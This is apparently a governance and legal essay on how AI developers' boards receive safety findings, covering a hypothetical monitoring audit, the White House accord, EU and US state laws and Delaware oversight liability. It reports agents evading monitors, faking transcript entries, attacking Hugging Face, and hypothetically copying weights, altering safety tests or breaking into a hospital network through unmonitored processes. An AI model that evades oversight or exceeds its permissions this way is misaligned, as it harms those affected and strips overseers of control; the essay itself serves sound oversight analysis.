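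These differences matter less for the controls around a model, such as monitoring and access rights, because those controls change more slowly. An examiner can also measure a company against its own written policy without resolving scientific disputes. If the policy requires a check on every action and the company checks only some, directors can understand the shortfall as easily as a shortage of capital. Supervisors could begin with findings like this while researchers work on better measures of danger. Directors might not act on them, though, since Silicon Valley Bank's directors left many clear findings unresolved.

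### A finding about monitoring

A hypothetical developer has an agent that writes and runs code inside the company. Company policy requires a monitor to record all the agent's actions so that staff can look for signs of misbehaviour. Testers compare one week of the monitor's records with separate server logs that the agent can't edit. The fake transcript entries at OpenAI are a reason for this precaution. The servers carried out 500,000 actions for the agent, and the monitor recorded 410,000 of them, or 82 per cent.

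A director needs to know which actions the monitor missed. If it missed 18 per cent of actions at random, the agent would have a 0.6 per cent chance of getting three particular actions past it (0.18³). But if it misses everything in one part of the system, an agent working there can take a thousand actions unseen. In this example, 80,000 of the 90,000 missed actions came from background processes, which are programs that keep running while the agent does something else.

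The testers used the server logs to reconstruct a random sample of 2,000 missing actions and found no harmful ones. This is reassuring but not conclusive. When a sample of *n* contains no cases, the upper limit of the true rate is about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, by a common rule of thumb. The limit here is 0.15 per cent, so up to about 135 of the 90,000 missing actions could still be harmful, even if the reviewers recognise harmful actions reliably.

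In the five parts that the OCC uses for banks, the finding could read as follows.

| Part | Content of the finding |
|---|---|
| Concern | In the week tested, the monitor recorded 82 per cent of the agent's actions. Company policy requires it to record all of them. |
| Cause | The monitor does not cover background processes, which engineers gave the agent in January without retesting the monitor. These account for 80,000 missing actions. The cause of the other 10,000 is unknown. |
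| Consequence | The agent could copy model weights or alter safety tests without staff noticing. A sample of 2,000 missing actions contained nothing harmful, but up to about 135 harmful actions could remain among the 90,000. |
| Corrective action | Management must prevent unmonitored actions immediately, explain the remaining gap, restore full coverage and retest the monitor whenever the agent gains a new tool. |
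| Commitment | The head of agent infrastructure will suspend the agent within 24 hours, until it can run only with every action recorded, and will complete the repair within 30 days. |

The head of safety testing should send this text to the CEO and every member of the board's safety committee at the same time. The infrastructure team should not send it, because its members left the gap and would be describing their own mistake. If METR had found the gap, METR would send the text under the contract clause proposed above.

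The finding should reach the committee within five working days of the test. Managers can use the first two days to correct factual errors. They may attach a reply but may not edit the finding, and a late reply does not delay it. Directors can then compare management's account with the original finding, whereas Signature Bank's directors waited months for the examiners' letter.

The head of agent infrastructure is responsible for the repair and answers to the committee for meeting the deadline. Internal audit, or an outside evaluator if the company has no auditors, then repeats the comparison over two full weeks. The testers also plant harmless actions in background processes and check whether the monitor records them. The committee closes the finding only if every action appears, because at this volume even 99 per cent coverage would leave 5,000 actions a week unrecorded. If full coverage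 is impossible, the board should change the policy openly instead of closing the finding.

The head of safety testing should call the committee's chair the same day there is any sign that the agent used an unmonitored process to exceed its permissions, for example by entering another company's system. The call should not wait until someone has established exactly what happened. In the Hugging Face case, requiring certainty would have delayed the call by at least a week.

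### Evidence, timing and dissent

The example gives directors about a page of text. A short finding is quick to read and discloses fewer secrets, but whoever shortens it also chooses what to omit. Sending everything also causes problems. When METR used AI agents to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts, the agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

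Directors could receive the short version and have the right to read the complete file on a secure company device. An outsider could check whether the short version is fair. METR did something similar in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). It read the unredacted text and assessed what Anthropic had chosen to remove.

A fixed schedule gives directors a report even when managers think nothing is wrong, and it makes a missing test easier to notice, but it can be slow. METR's publications list dates its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report to 20 October and 5 November, 67 and 83 days after the report. Reports triggered by specific events are faster, but somebody has to decide that an event meets the definition, and a manager with a launch to deliver may decide that it doesn't. Numerical thresholds leave less room for this than words such as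 "significant". A committee could use triggers for new findings and review all open findings every quarter, along with a list of tests that staff planned but did not run.

Staff who disagree with a finding, or with management's reply, should be able to add their reasons to the file. Otherwise, directors can mistake a narrow decision for a unanimous one. Anthropic already sends its board the internal comments on each Risk Report. The main drawback is that people write differently for a permanent record. Some may object to everything to protect themselves, while others may keep quiet because a court could later read what they wrote. A limit of one page per objection would discourage people from objecting to everything. Letting staff withhold their names might make the others more willing to write, although colleagues on a small team would often guess the author.

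### Private sessions, advisers and the power to stop a release

Directors may learn more from the head of safety testing when no executive is in the room. CNBC reports that Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, said former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to the three and to outside groups. People with that fear are unlikely to criticise an executive to their face. But an absent executive can't correct a mistake, and may come to treat safety staff as informers. A committee can reduce both problems by holding a private session at every meeting, so that nobody has to request one, and by asking management afterwards to respond to any serious factual claim.

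Most directors would also need technical help to question the monitoring finding. An adviser could tell them to ask whether the missing actions were random. But good advisers are scarce, and many work for developers or hope to. Directors might also start to defer to the adviser instead of management. Outside evaluators have the right skills, but they shouldn't advise a committee on their own findings. Even the best adviser will sometimes have no answer. After the Hugging Face investigation, Greenblatt admitted that he lacked good methods for understanding what large groups of agents are doing and why, according to Mother Jones. Directors should hear about gaps like this before they approve wider use of such agents.

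Committees that can only advise have to persuade the CEO, who may have promised customers a launch date. A veto gives them more leverage and gives managers a reason to answer their questions fully. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release, and GovAI suggests that Anthropic could require its board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. But part-time directors may block a safe model because they misunderstand a test, or approve a dangerous one, which would make it harder for anyone below them to object. Managers might also write milder findings if they knew that a severe one could stop a launch.

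A narrower veto would avoid some of this. In the monitoring example, the CEO could decide how to repair the gap and when to release other products, but the agent could resume work without full monitoring only if the committee agreed. The committee would have to record its reasons and set an expiry date for its permission. Directors would then make one decision that they can understand and leave management to run the company.

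## What laws and the White House accord require of boards

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies promised to have an independent board committee receive safety findings and insist on repairs, but no court can enforce that promise. Laws in the European Union and several US states are binding, but they mostly regulate the company as a whole and seldom mention its directors.

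### The accord's four layers

President Donald Trump signed the accord with five chief executives: Amodei of Anthropic, Musk of xAI, Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sundar Pichai of Google. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed. Microsoft's CEO and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

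The accord fills one page and describes four "layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. In the first layer, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats, and makes sure its models do not hack into other systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the wording on hacking to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

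In the second layer, an internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.

The fourth layer is an "independent committee of the board of directors". The committee oversees the teams that operate the controls and receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors. It must also "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

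Taken literally, this would give directors much better information than most get now. The reports would come from the people who run and test the controls, whereas OpenAI promised its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) briefings from management. But a company could argue that a quarterly summary that executives compile from the teams' reports is enough.

The duty to see that "any issues" are fixed is also broad. Unless the committee leaves minor fixes to management, this duty could distract directors as much as having to sign off on every fix once distracted directors of US banks.

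The layers resemble the three lines model with an external auditor added, but only the external auditor and the board committee have to be independent. The internal team could report to the head of research, who could decide its budget and its members' pay.

### The December timetable

Representatives of the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026 to discuss how to carry out the accord. SpaceX attended as the owner of xAI. CNA (2026) quotes the following dates from the White House's statement on the meeting.

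| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the accord |

The board commitment is the weakest of these. The White House wrote that the companies had "committed" to the minimum standards, but only that each "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by the January date.

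A company without a suitable committee could hire its external auditor a month before the committee first meets, so management would have chosen the auditor and negotiated the contract. The new safety committee could correct this at its first meeting by reviewing the contract and taking over the power to renew or end it. At a listed company, the audit committee appoints the firm that audits the accounts, so that the auditor does not owe its job to the managers whose figures it checks.

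The committee may also meet on the day the minimum standards are due. Directors could then check whether the company had written its standards and hired the right people, but they would have little evidence of whether the controls work. They will probably learn more at the second and third meetings, but the White House statement, as CNA quotes it, sets no dates for those.

### What the accord leaves open

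The accord does not define "independent". Under stock exchange rules, a director generally does not count as independent if they recently worked for the company, received large payments from it or have a close relative among its executives. A director who owns a small stake in one of the company's suppliers can still qualify, as can an old friend of the CEO, unless the board decides that the friendship would affect the director's judgement. A stricter test could exclude people with a significant financial interest in a quick launch, but this might rule out many directors who own the company's shares.

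OpenAI and Anthropic already had committees that could take on the role. OpenAI's is the SSC, whose power to halt releases comes from the attorneys general's conditions. The SSC belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, not that of the business that trains the models, and the accord does not specify which board it means. Anthropic disclosed its safety and risk committee in its prospectus and named two members, neither of whom is an Anthropic executive.

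Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia could extend the duties of their audit committees to cover the accord. This would be quick, but the committees would then have to split the same few hours between AI safety and the accounts. SpaceX does not appear to have named a board committee for xAI's models.

The accord sets no threshold for what counts as a serious finding, no deadline for reporting one to the committee and no minimum content for a report. It also gives the committee no power to stop a release. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. For example, a team that found that a monitor missed 18 per cent of an agent's actions could treat the gap as ordinary engineering work, and the committee might never hear of it.

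The case for leaving such details out is much stronger for technical tests than for reporting. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete, and that developers know things about their models that regulators may not. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write common standards. However, a rule that directors must see a serious finding within five days would not go out of date when a new model came out.

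The accord sets no penalty for a company that does nothing, and the National Law Review adds that it puts no federal agency in charge of checking compliance. *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written for Homeland Security News Wire by a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investment, compares the accord with that committee's agreements, which by law had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. It objects that the companies only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, wording that a government lawyer would strike out because nobody could prove a breach.

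The criticism is fair, but it omits a firmer sentence near the end of the accord, in which the signatories declare that their companies "are committed to doing this". A company that falsely claimed in public to have a working committee might also break other laws against deceiving customers or investors. But those laws would punish the false claim, not the missing committee, so a company that made no claims would face little risk under them.

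Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Even if no one enforces the accord, employees and shareholders can now ask each company which directors sit on the committee and when they last met the auditor.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more precise about boards. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the EU regards as posing systemic risks. These are dangers large enough to affect the public across the EU, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model.

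Companies that sign this chapter agree to assign four responsibilities. Under the Code, the arrangements in the table are presumed sufficient for a large company, but the company may also show that a different arrangement works.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks | A board committee, such as the risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
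| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research and products, and the managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners, carrying out risk assessments and monitoring the process | At least one executive who is not also in charge of research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the process is adequate | A chief auditor or similar person, with an internal audit team and outside help where appropriate |

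This is essentially the three lines model with a board committee above it. Signatories also agree that their boards and top executives will oversee whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A board that accepts a finding about poor monitoring but leaves the monitoring team without engineers would struggle to show that it had met this commitment.

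The third responsibility may be awkward for OpenAI, because Mia Glaese is in charge of both safety and research there. If OpenAI names her as the executive responsible for support and monitoring, it can't rely on the presumption and has to justify its arrangement another way. It could avoid the problem by naming an executive with no research goals to meet.

The Code requires assurance to reach the board or "another suitable independent body", but it doesn't set a form or deadline for individual findings. Which bodies qualify as suitable and independent is also open to interpretation. OpenAI's SSC would probably qualify. A council of senior staff like those at Google would be a doubtful choice, because its members answer to the executives whose work it reviews.

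Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. Nvidia was not on the European Commission's list of signatories in August 2025.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the law behind it, the EU's AI Act, binds every company that offers such a model in the EU. Under Article 55, these companies must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The article does not mention the board. Companies that sign the Code may use it to show that they comply, and others must show this by other means. Meta therefore has the same legal duties as Google, but it has not promised to organise its board in a particular way.

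The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. The company pays the fine, and the AI Act contains no separate penalty for its directors.

### State laws in the US

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices for making sure that staff carry out the framework's procedures. The act does not require these practices to involve the board, so a company could comply by describing a committee of executives. Every quarter, however, directors must receive the reports that employees make through the act's anonymous channel.

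SB 53 can make a developer's voluntary promise about its board binding, because a developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. For example, if the framework requires the head of safety to send every serious finding to a board committee within five days, sending one after three weeks is a violation.

It therefore matters which document contains a promise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* promises that material updates to the framework will be presented to the SSC. That promise should be enforceable because OpenAI wrote the framework partly to comply with California law. The longer Preparedness Framework may not have the same legal status. Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework for California, so its promise to send Risk Reports to directors may be enforceable only if that framework includes it.

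This also gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A lawyer may replace a five-day deadline in a draft with "in a timely manner", because the company would be unlikely to be penalised for missing a deadline it had not set. Developers can also change their frameworks, provided they publish any material change and their reasons for it within 30 days. A minimum reporting deadline in the law would remove the advantage of vague wording.

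New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's approach, requiring developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents to the state. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. The department already supervises banks, so its staff know how to put findings before directors, but the act does not appear to give them a procedure for doing so at AI developers.

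New York and California set deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities but not to a company's board. New York requires a report to the state within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A state official could therefore learn of an incident before the directors do. Companies can easily prevent this by sending the board committee a copy of every report on the day they file it.

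Both states penalize the company, not individual directors. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In New York, the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes, whereas its maximum EU fine would be $600 million, or 11 days' revenue. The state penalties are probably too small to change a launch decision on their own. However, several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit can cost a company more than the penalty.

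Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement from 2028. An audit could give directors an outside opinion if the auditor sends them the full report. If the auditor sends it only to management, directors would again have to ask for the report or rely on a summary.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Registration could help a board committee choose a competent auditor. Certification could weaken the board's oversight if directors treated a certificate as a reason to stop asking questions.

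### Should the law require a board safety committee?

The accord's signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify" the four layers one day. Law professors Jennifer Fan and Xuan-Thao Nguyen had already proposed a legal requirement for the fourth layer in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), arguing that states should amend their corporate law to require every AI startup to have an AI Safety Committee on its board.

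The committee would consist of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. It would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, arrange regular safety audits and hold management to the framework. Fan and Nguyen believe that unusual corporate structures have not protected safety work well enough, and cite the safety researchers who left OpenAI in May 2024.

A legal requirement would have clear advantages over the accord. It would apply to companies that refused to sign, and it would prevent a new CEO or a hostile board from abolishing the committee. Safety staff would always have somewhere to send a finding, even at a company whose founder saw no need for a safety department.

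The proposal covers startups, so it might not reach Alphabet, Meta or Nvidia. The committee would study AI's risks to the corporation and work for the benefit of shareholders, but many of the worst risks fall on people outside the company. The new threshold for bank examiners' findings has the same limitation. The committee could only recommend a compliance framework, and the proposal does not give it a veto over releases.

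Finding members might be harder still. Few people understand frontier models well and have no ties to a developer, and Fan and Nguyen would draw some of the experts from AI laboratories. They suggest the National Venture Capital Association could publish a list of candidates, but the association represents investors in the companies these directors would oversee. A university or a public agency could keep the list instead.

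Fan and Nguyen acknowledge that the committee would cost startups money they need for building models, but they consider this acceptable because of the danger. The expense would be trivial for OpenAI or Anthropic but could be a burden for a company with 20 employees, so a law could apply only above a certain level of revenue or computing power, as SB 53 does.

A more serious objection is that a required committee may accomplish little. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had the risk committee that US rules required, yet directors left serious findings open for more than a year. OpenAI's SSC existed throughout the summer of 2026, when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The committee's members may not have known beforehand that the test environment was weak, so the example does not show that the committee failed. It does suggest that a law should regulate what information directors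 receive as well as which committees they form.

A fixed structure could also prevent companies from finding better ones. OpenAI's committee is part of its nonprofit parent's board, and Anthropic's trustees can order an outside review without being directors. A statute that recognised only committees of the operating company's board might force both companies to rearrange bodies that already provide some of the oversight. The Society for Corporate Governance made a similar argument about internal audit.

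State corporate law also applies only to companies incorporated in that state. If Delaware required a safety committee, a company that disliked the rule could reincorporate elsewhere, as SpaceX did in 2024 when it left Delaware for Texas. A federal law, or a condition for selling models in a state, would be harder to avoid.

Fan and Nguyen's main precedent suggests the milder solution of requiring disclosure. The passage they quote from a federal securities regulation requires a company to "state whether or not" it has three standing committees. They cite the regulation as requiring listed companies to have those committees and independent directors, but these requirements come mainly from stock exchange rules.

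A similar rule could require AI developers to disclose which directors oversee safety, what ties those directors have to the company, which reports they receive and how quickly. A developer without a committee would have to explain why. The rule would allow different structures and cost little. Outsiders could also check the disclosures against the facts later, for example after an incident. But a company could comply by disclosing a poor arrangement, and a founder who controls most of the votes might not care what shareholders thought of it.

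The best first step would probably be to combine that disclosure with one binding duty to send serious findings to independent directors within a fixed number of days. The company would have to name the directors who receive the findings, but it would not have to set up a committee. Company law determines whether directors who then ignore a finding can be held personally liable.

### Binding duties and voluntary promises

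| Subject | Binding | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| Board safety committee | OpenAI only, under the attorneys general's conditions | White House accord: an independent board committee; EU Code: a board committee or another independent body |
| Reports to directors | SB 53: employees' reports every quarter, and any reports to directors that a company promises in its SB 53 framework | Accord: reports from control teams and auditors; EU Code: assurance that the risk process is adequate |
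| Published governance practices | SB 53 now; RAISE Act from January 2027 | None in the accord |
| Audits | Illinois's SB 315 from 2028 | Accord: an external auditor by 31 December 2026; EU Code: internal audit, with outside assurance where appropriate |
| Penalties on the company | EU AI Act: up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; SB 53: up to $1 million per violation; RAISE Act: up to $1 million, then $3 million | None in the accord |

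## When Delaware law holds directors liable for ignoring safety findings

Under Delaware law, directors who ignore a safety finding may have to compensate their company for the resulting damage, but only if they acted in bad faith. Delaware law governs directors' duties at most frontier developers because those companies are incorporated there, wherever their offices are. The state's oversight duty requires directors to set up a system that informs them of central risks, and to act on the warnings they receive.

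Directors can breach this duty in two ways. A no-system claim, as it is called here, alleges that they made no real attempt to set up a reporting system for the board. An ignored-warning claim alleges that they had a system but knowingly disregarded what they learned from it. For either claim, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty and were not just careless.

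### How the duty developed

The duty takes its name from *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), a case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to send it patients, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The judge, William Allen, thought the shareholders' case was weak and approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. He also wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that the company has a proper reporting system. McLaughlin and McGovern (2020) quote his description of a system designed to provide "to senior management and to the board itself timely, accurate information", so a system that reports only to the CEO would fall short.

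Delaware's highest court settled the standard ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. A bank had paid $50 million because its staff failed to report a customer's suspicious transactions. The court adopted Allen's approach, set out the two kinds of claim and required proof that directors knew they were not doing their job. The bank's directors won because they had a compliance department that reported to them, and the shareholders had mostly inferred the directors' failure from the bad outcome.

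Shareholders seldom got further than this until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in which the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a no-system claim to proceed. The case arose from a 2015 outbreak of listeria in Blue Bell Creameries ice cream that killed three people. VanHofwegen, in a case summary also titled *Marchand v. Barnhill*, counts ten reports of listeria that managers received in the year before the outbreak and that allegedly never reached the board. That year's board minutes did not mention them. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report dangers. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The judges said neither was a system for the board to monitor food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

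Later in 2019 the Court of Chancery let an ignored-warning claim proceed against the directors of Clovis Oncology, a company developing a lung cancer drug. Under the trial's rules, a patient counted as responding only if a later scan confirmed the first result. Managers also counted unconfirmed responses, which made the drug look more effective, and shareholders alleged that the directors could see this from their board papers. An AI developer's directors would be in a similar position if managers changed how they scored a dangerous-capability test and the board papers showed the change.

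In January 2023, a Delaware court ruled in a case about McDonald's that officers, meaning senior executives, owe a duty of oversight, as directors do. Shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment. Officers must watch for serious problems within their own area and report them upward, and a CEO's duty generally covers the whole company. Under the same rule, a head of safety at an AI developer who deliberately kept a dangerous flaw from the CEO and the board could be personally liable.

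The most useful recent decision for reporting lines concerns Teligent, a bankrupt drug maker. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*, the court decided in September 2025 that a board does not meet even the minimum standard if it lets management choose whether and when to report on compliance. Teligent allegedly had no committee responsible for drug regulation and no rule requiring managers to report regulatory problems to the directors. The court let claims proceed against the CEO and the chief scientific officer for failing to report problems they knew about. It dismissed those against the chief financial officer because drug regulation was not part of his job.

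Under this ruling, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would look weak on its own, because it does not require managers to send test reports to directors. But management has also promised the Safety and Security Committee briefings that go well beyond what Teligent allegedly had.

### Why shareholders must show bad faith

Directors decide with incomplete information, and after a disaster almost any earlier warning looks obvious. If they had to pay damages for every mistake, capable people might refuse to join boards, and those who did join might block every risky project. A frontier developer's directors could face damages far larger than their fees or savings.

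Delaware also lets a company's charter spare directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have such a clause. The clause cannot cover bad faith or disloyalty, and since *Stone v. Ritter*, a conscious failure of oversight has counted as disloyalty. A shareholder who wants damages from the directors therefore has to prove that they consciously failed in their oversight, not just that they were careless. *Algorithmic Oversight* (Matera, 2026) describes the bad faith in oversight cases as a sustained failure.

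Most of the famous decisions concern only whether a case may continue. At that stage the judge assumes that the shareholders' specific allegations are true, so the rulings against the directors of Blue Bell, Clovis and Boeing established that the claims were plausible, not that anyone had acted in bad faith. The two sides usually settle after such a ruling. In an $8 billion claim, shareholders accused Meta's directors and officers of letting Facebook break a government order on users' privacy. The case went to trial in July 2025, and the parties settled on the second day. Yehonatan Shiman notes on CLS Blue Sky Blog that it was perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public company to reach trial.

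Blue Bell's directors went through a full trial from February to late March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) links this to the company's thin insurance, since insurers have often funded settlements of similar claims elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, although their testimony about how warnings reached them had surprised the court. The court appears not to have published its decision by December 2026. If the directors win despite ten reports that allegedly never reached them, other boards will have less reason to fear a judgment, though they may still fear years of litigation.

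### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing's shareholders used their right to inspect company records to find out what the directors had known, and then sued the directors.

According to their complaint, safety findings had no established route to the board. No committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee oversaw risk in general but concentrated on financial matters, and safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda. When directors discussed the 737 MAX before the crashes, they mostly heard about production schedules, costs and sales. No rule required managers to report safety problems to the board. The CEO told the board about operations as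 he saw fit, and employees' safety complaints went to management groups that had no duty to pass them on.

In their complaint, the shareholders were equally critical of how the CEO and directors responded to the first crash. The CEO first wrote to the directors about it a week later. The board held its first call about it more than three weeks after the crash, and attendance was optional. According to the shareholders, directors treated the crash largely as a publicity problem and accepted management's assurance that the aircraft was safe. In February 2019, the month before the second crash, they decided to delay their own investigation until the regulators had finished.

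On 7 September 2021 the judge, Morgan Zurn, let both kinds of oversight claim against the directors proceed. Safety was as central to an aircraft maker as food safety was to Blue Bell, and occasional reports at management's discretion did not give the board a system for monitoring it. Boeing could not rely on its dealings with the aviation regulator, because a regulator's checks do not inform directors. The first crash was also a warning, which the directors had allegedly chosen to disregard.

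The shareholders also had unusually good evidence that the directors knew what they should have done. David Calhoun, then the lead director, had told journalists that the board responded promptly and actively, but the board's own records did not support this. Zurn took his statements as a sign that the directors understood their duty and knew they had not met it.

The parties settled for $237.5 million in November 2021, and the court approved the settlement the following February. According to ISS's *Investors Await Boeing 737 MAX Settlement*, insurers paid Boeing the entire sum on the directors' behalf. The victims' families had to rely on separate lawsuits.

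The other terms matter more for reporting lines. Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by lawyers for the shareholders, lists them. Boeing agreed to:

- require its chief aerospace safety officer and chief compliance officer to report to the board's Aerospace Safety Committee;
- add a director with experience of aviation, engineering or product safety, and keep at least three directors with relevant knowledge;
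- write into its bylaws that different people must serve as CEO and chair;
- run a programme for five years in which an ombudsperson receives employees' safety concerns;
- publish information about its safety programmes.

The first of these terms created the reporting duty that the board had lacked. The ombudsperson was a weaker addition because that person reports to the chief aerospace safety officer and so remains inside management.

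On 5 January 2024, with the new arrangements in place, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight over Portland, Oregon, because workers had removed its bolts for a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn dismissed the case on 13 August 2026. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* reports that 95 pages of the complaint described routine reports and presentations to the board over three years, including warnings about suppliers, inexperienced workers and poor quality control. The shareholders argued that the board had ignored these warnings. Zurn found that the board had strong reporting arrangements and had used its judgement in responding to what it learned.

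The reforms therefore gave the directors a legal defence but did not stop an aircraft from leaving the factory with bolts missing. Directors at an AI developer could similarly set up an excellent reporting line, respond poorly to what they learn from it, and still be safe from this kind of suit.

### Breaking the law and taking a business risk

Delaware courts are more willing to hold directors liable for ignoring warnings that the company is breaking the law than for ignoring warnings that it may lose money. In a 2009 case, shareholders accused Citigroup's directors of ignoring signs of the US housing market's collapse, which cost the bank tens of billions of dollars. The court dismissed the oversight claim because the mortgage investments were legal and deciding how much risk to take was the directors' job. If judges reviewed such decisions after every loss, directors would have little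 room to take risks.

Directors may weigh the risk that a lawful product will fail, but they may not break the law, even if they expect the profit to exceed the fine. They therefore may not ignore a safety rule because it is too expensive to follow.

The closest precedent for many AI findings is probably a 2022 decision about SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers had used one of its products to break into its customers' systems. The directors had allegedly not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years, although it was plainly central to the business. The court thought the board's reporting system was poor, but it dismissed the shareholders' case because they had not shown bad faith or identified a law that the company had broken. Like the hackers, a criminal who misuses an AI model is an outsider, so directors of an AI developer would cite SolarWinds in their defence.

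A safety law can weaken that defence. In the earlier example, a monitor records only 82 per cent of an agent's actions. If no rule requires more, directors can treat the gap as a business risk and weigh the cost of a repair against the likely harm. But if the developer has promised in its SB 53 framework to record every action, the same test result shows directors that the company is breaking the law. Directors who let the agent keep running because customers are waiting would struggle to defend this as a business judgement. Defending it would be much easier if the framework had promised only "appropriate" monitoring.

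It is less settled how much an AI company's board must do when the law doesn't specify. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* observes that rules in other fields give directors a baseline. For example, a listed company's audit committee must have a written charter, and directors who meet such requirements can reasonably expect that no court will find they utterly failed in their duty. AI regulation is too fragmented to give them much of a baseline. The law firm advises boards to consider AI risk across the whole company, because scattered checks by operating staff would not meet the duty.

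*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) found in May 2026 that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026) argues that the bad-faith standard will stay the same and that only the evidence of good faith will change. If so, existing cases are a fair guide to how judges would treat claims against an AI developer's directors.

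Directors owe the oversight duty to the company, so shareholders can recover only what the company lost, for instance through fines, lawsuits or departing customers. The duty therefore protects the public only to the extent that harm to the public also costs the company money. This limit matters especially for catastrophic risks. If a model helped someone cause enormous harm but nobody could make the developer pay for it, the shareholders' claim would be small.

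### Three invented AI boards

Suppose three Delaware companies sell only AI models. At each, an agent evades monitoring and breaks into a hospital's network, and the company pays $300 million in settlements and penalties. Shareholders then sue the directors to recover the money. The table gives a rough estimate, based on the cases above, of how strong each claim would be.

| What the board did | If the company broke no safety law | If the company broke the safety framework it must follow under SB 53 |
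|---|---|---|
| Set up no reporting system | Fairly strong | Strong |
| Received the finding and did nothing | Doubtful | Strong |
| Discussed the finding, recorded its reasons and released the model | Very weak | Weak if directors reasonably believed the release was lawful; strong if they knew it was not |

At the company without a reporting system, the head of testing reports to the CEO, who tells the directors about safety only when he thinks they need to know. There is nothing about test results in two years of board minutes. These facts closely resemble those at Blue Bell, at Boeing before the crashes, and at Teligent. Model safety is also central to a company whose only product is its models. A failure-of-oversight claim would be harder to bring against the directors of a company like Alphabet, who could point to several other large businesses that needed their attention.

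Directors could defeat this claim with very little oversight, however. A committee that met twice a year and heard from the head of testing might be enough, even if it asked poor questions. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have not published a route for safety findings to reach their directors, but an unpublished one would be an equally good defence.

In March, the directors of the company that did nothing receive the monitoring finding, and the minutes record that they "noted" it. In September, the agent uses one of the unmonitored processes to enter the hospital's network. If a law required full monitoring, Clovis is the nearest precedent. Without such a law, the directors would argue that they had accepted a business risk, as in Citigroup.

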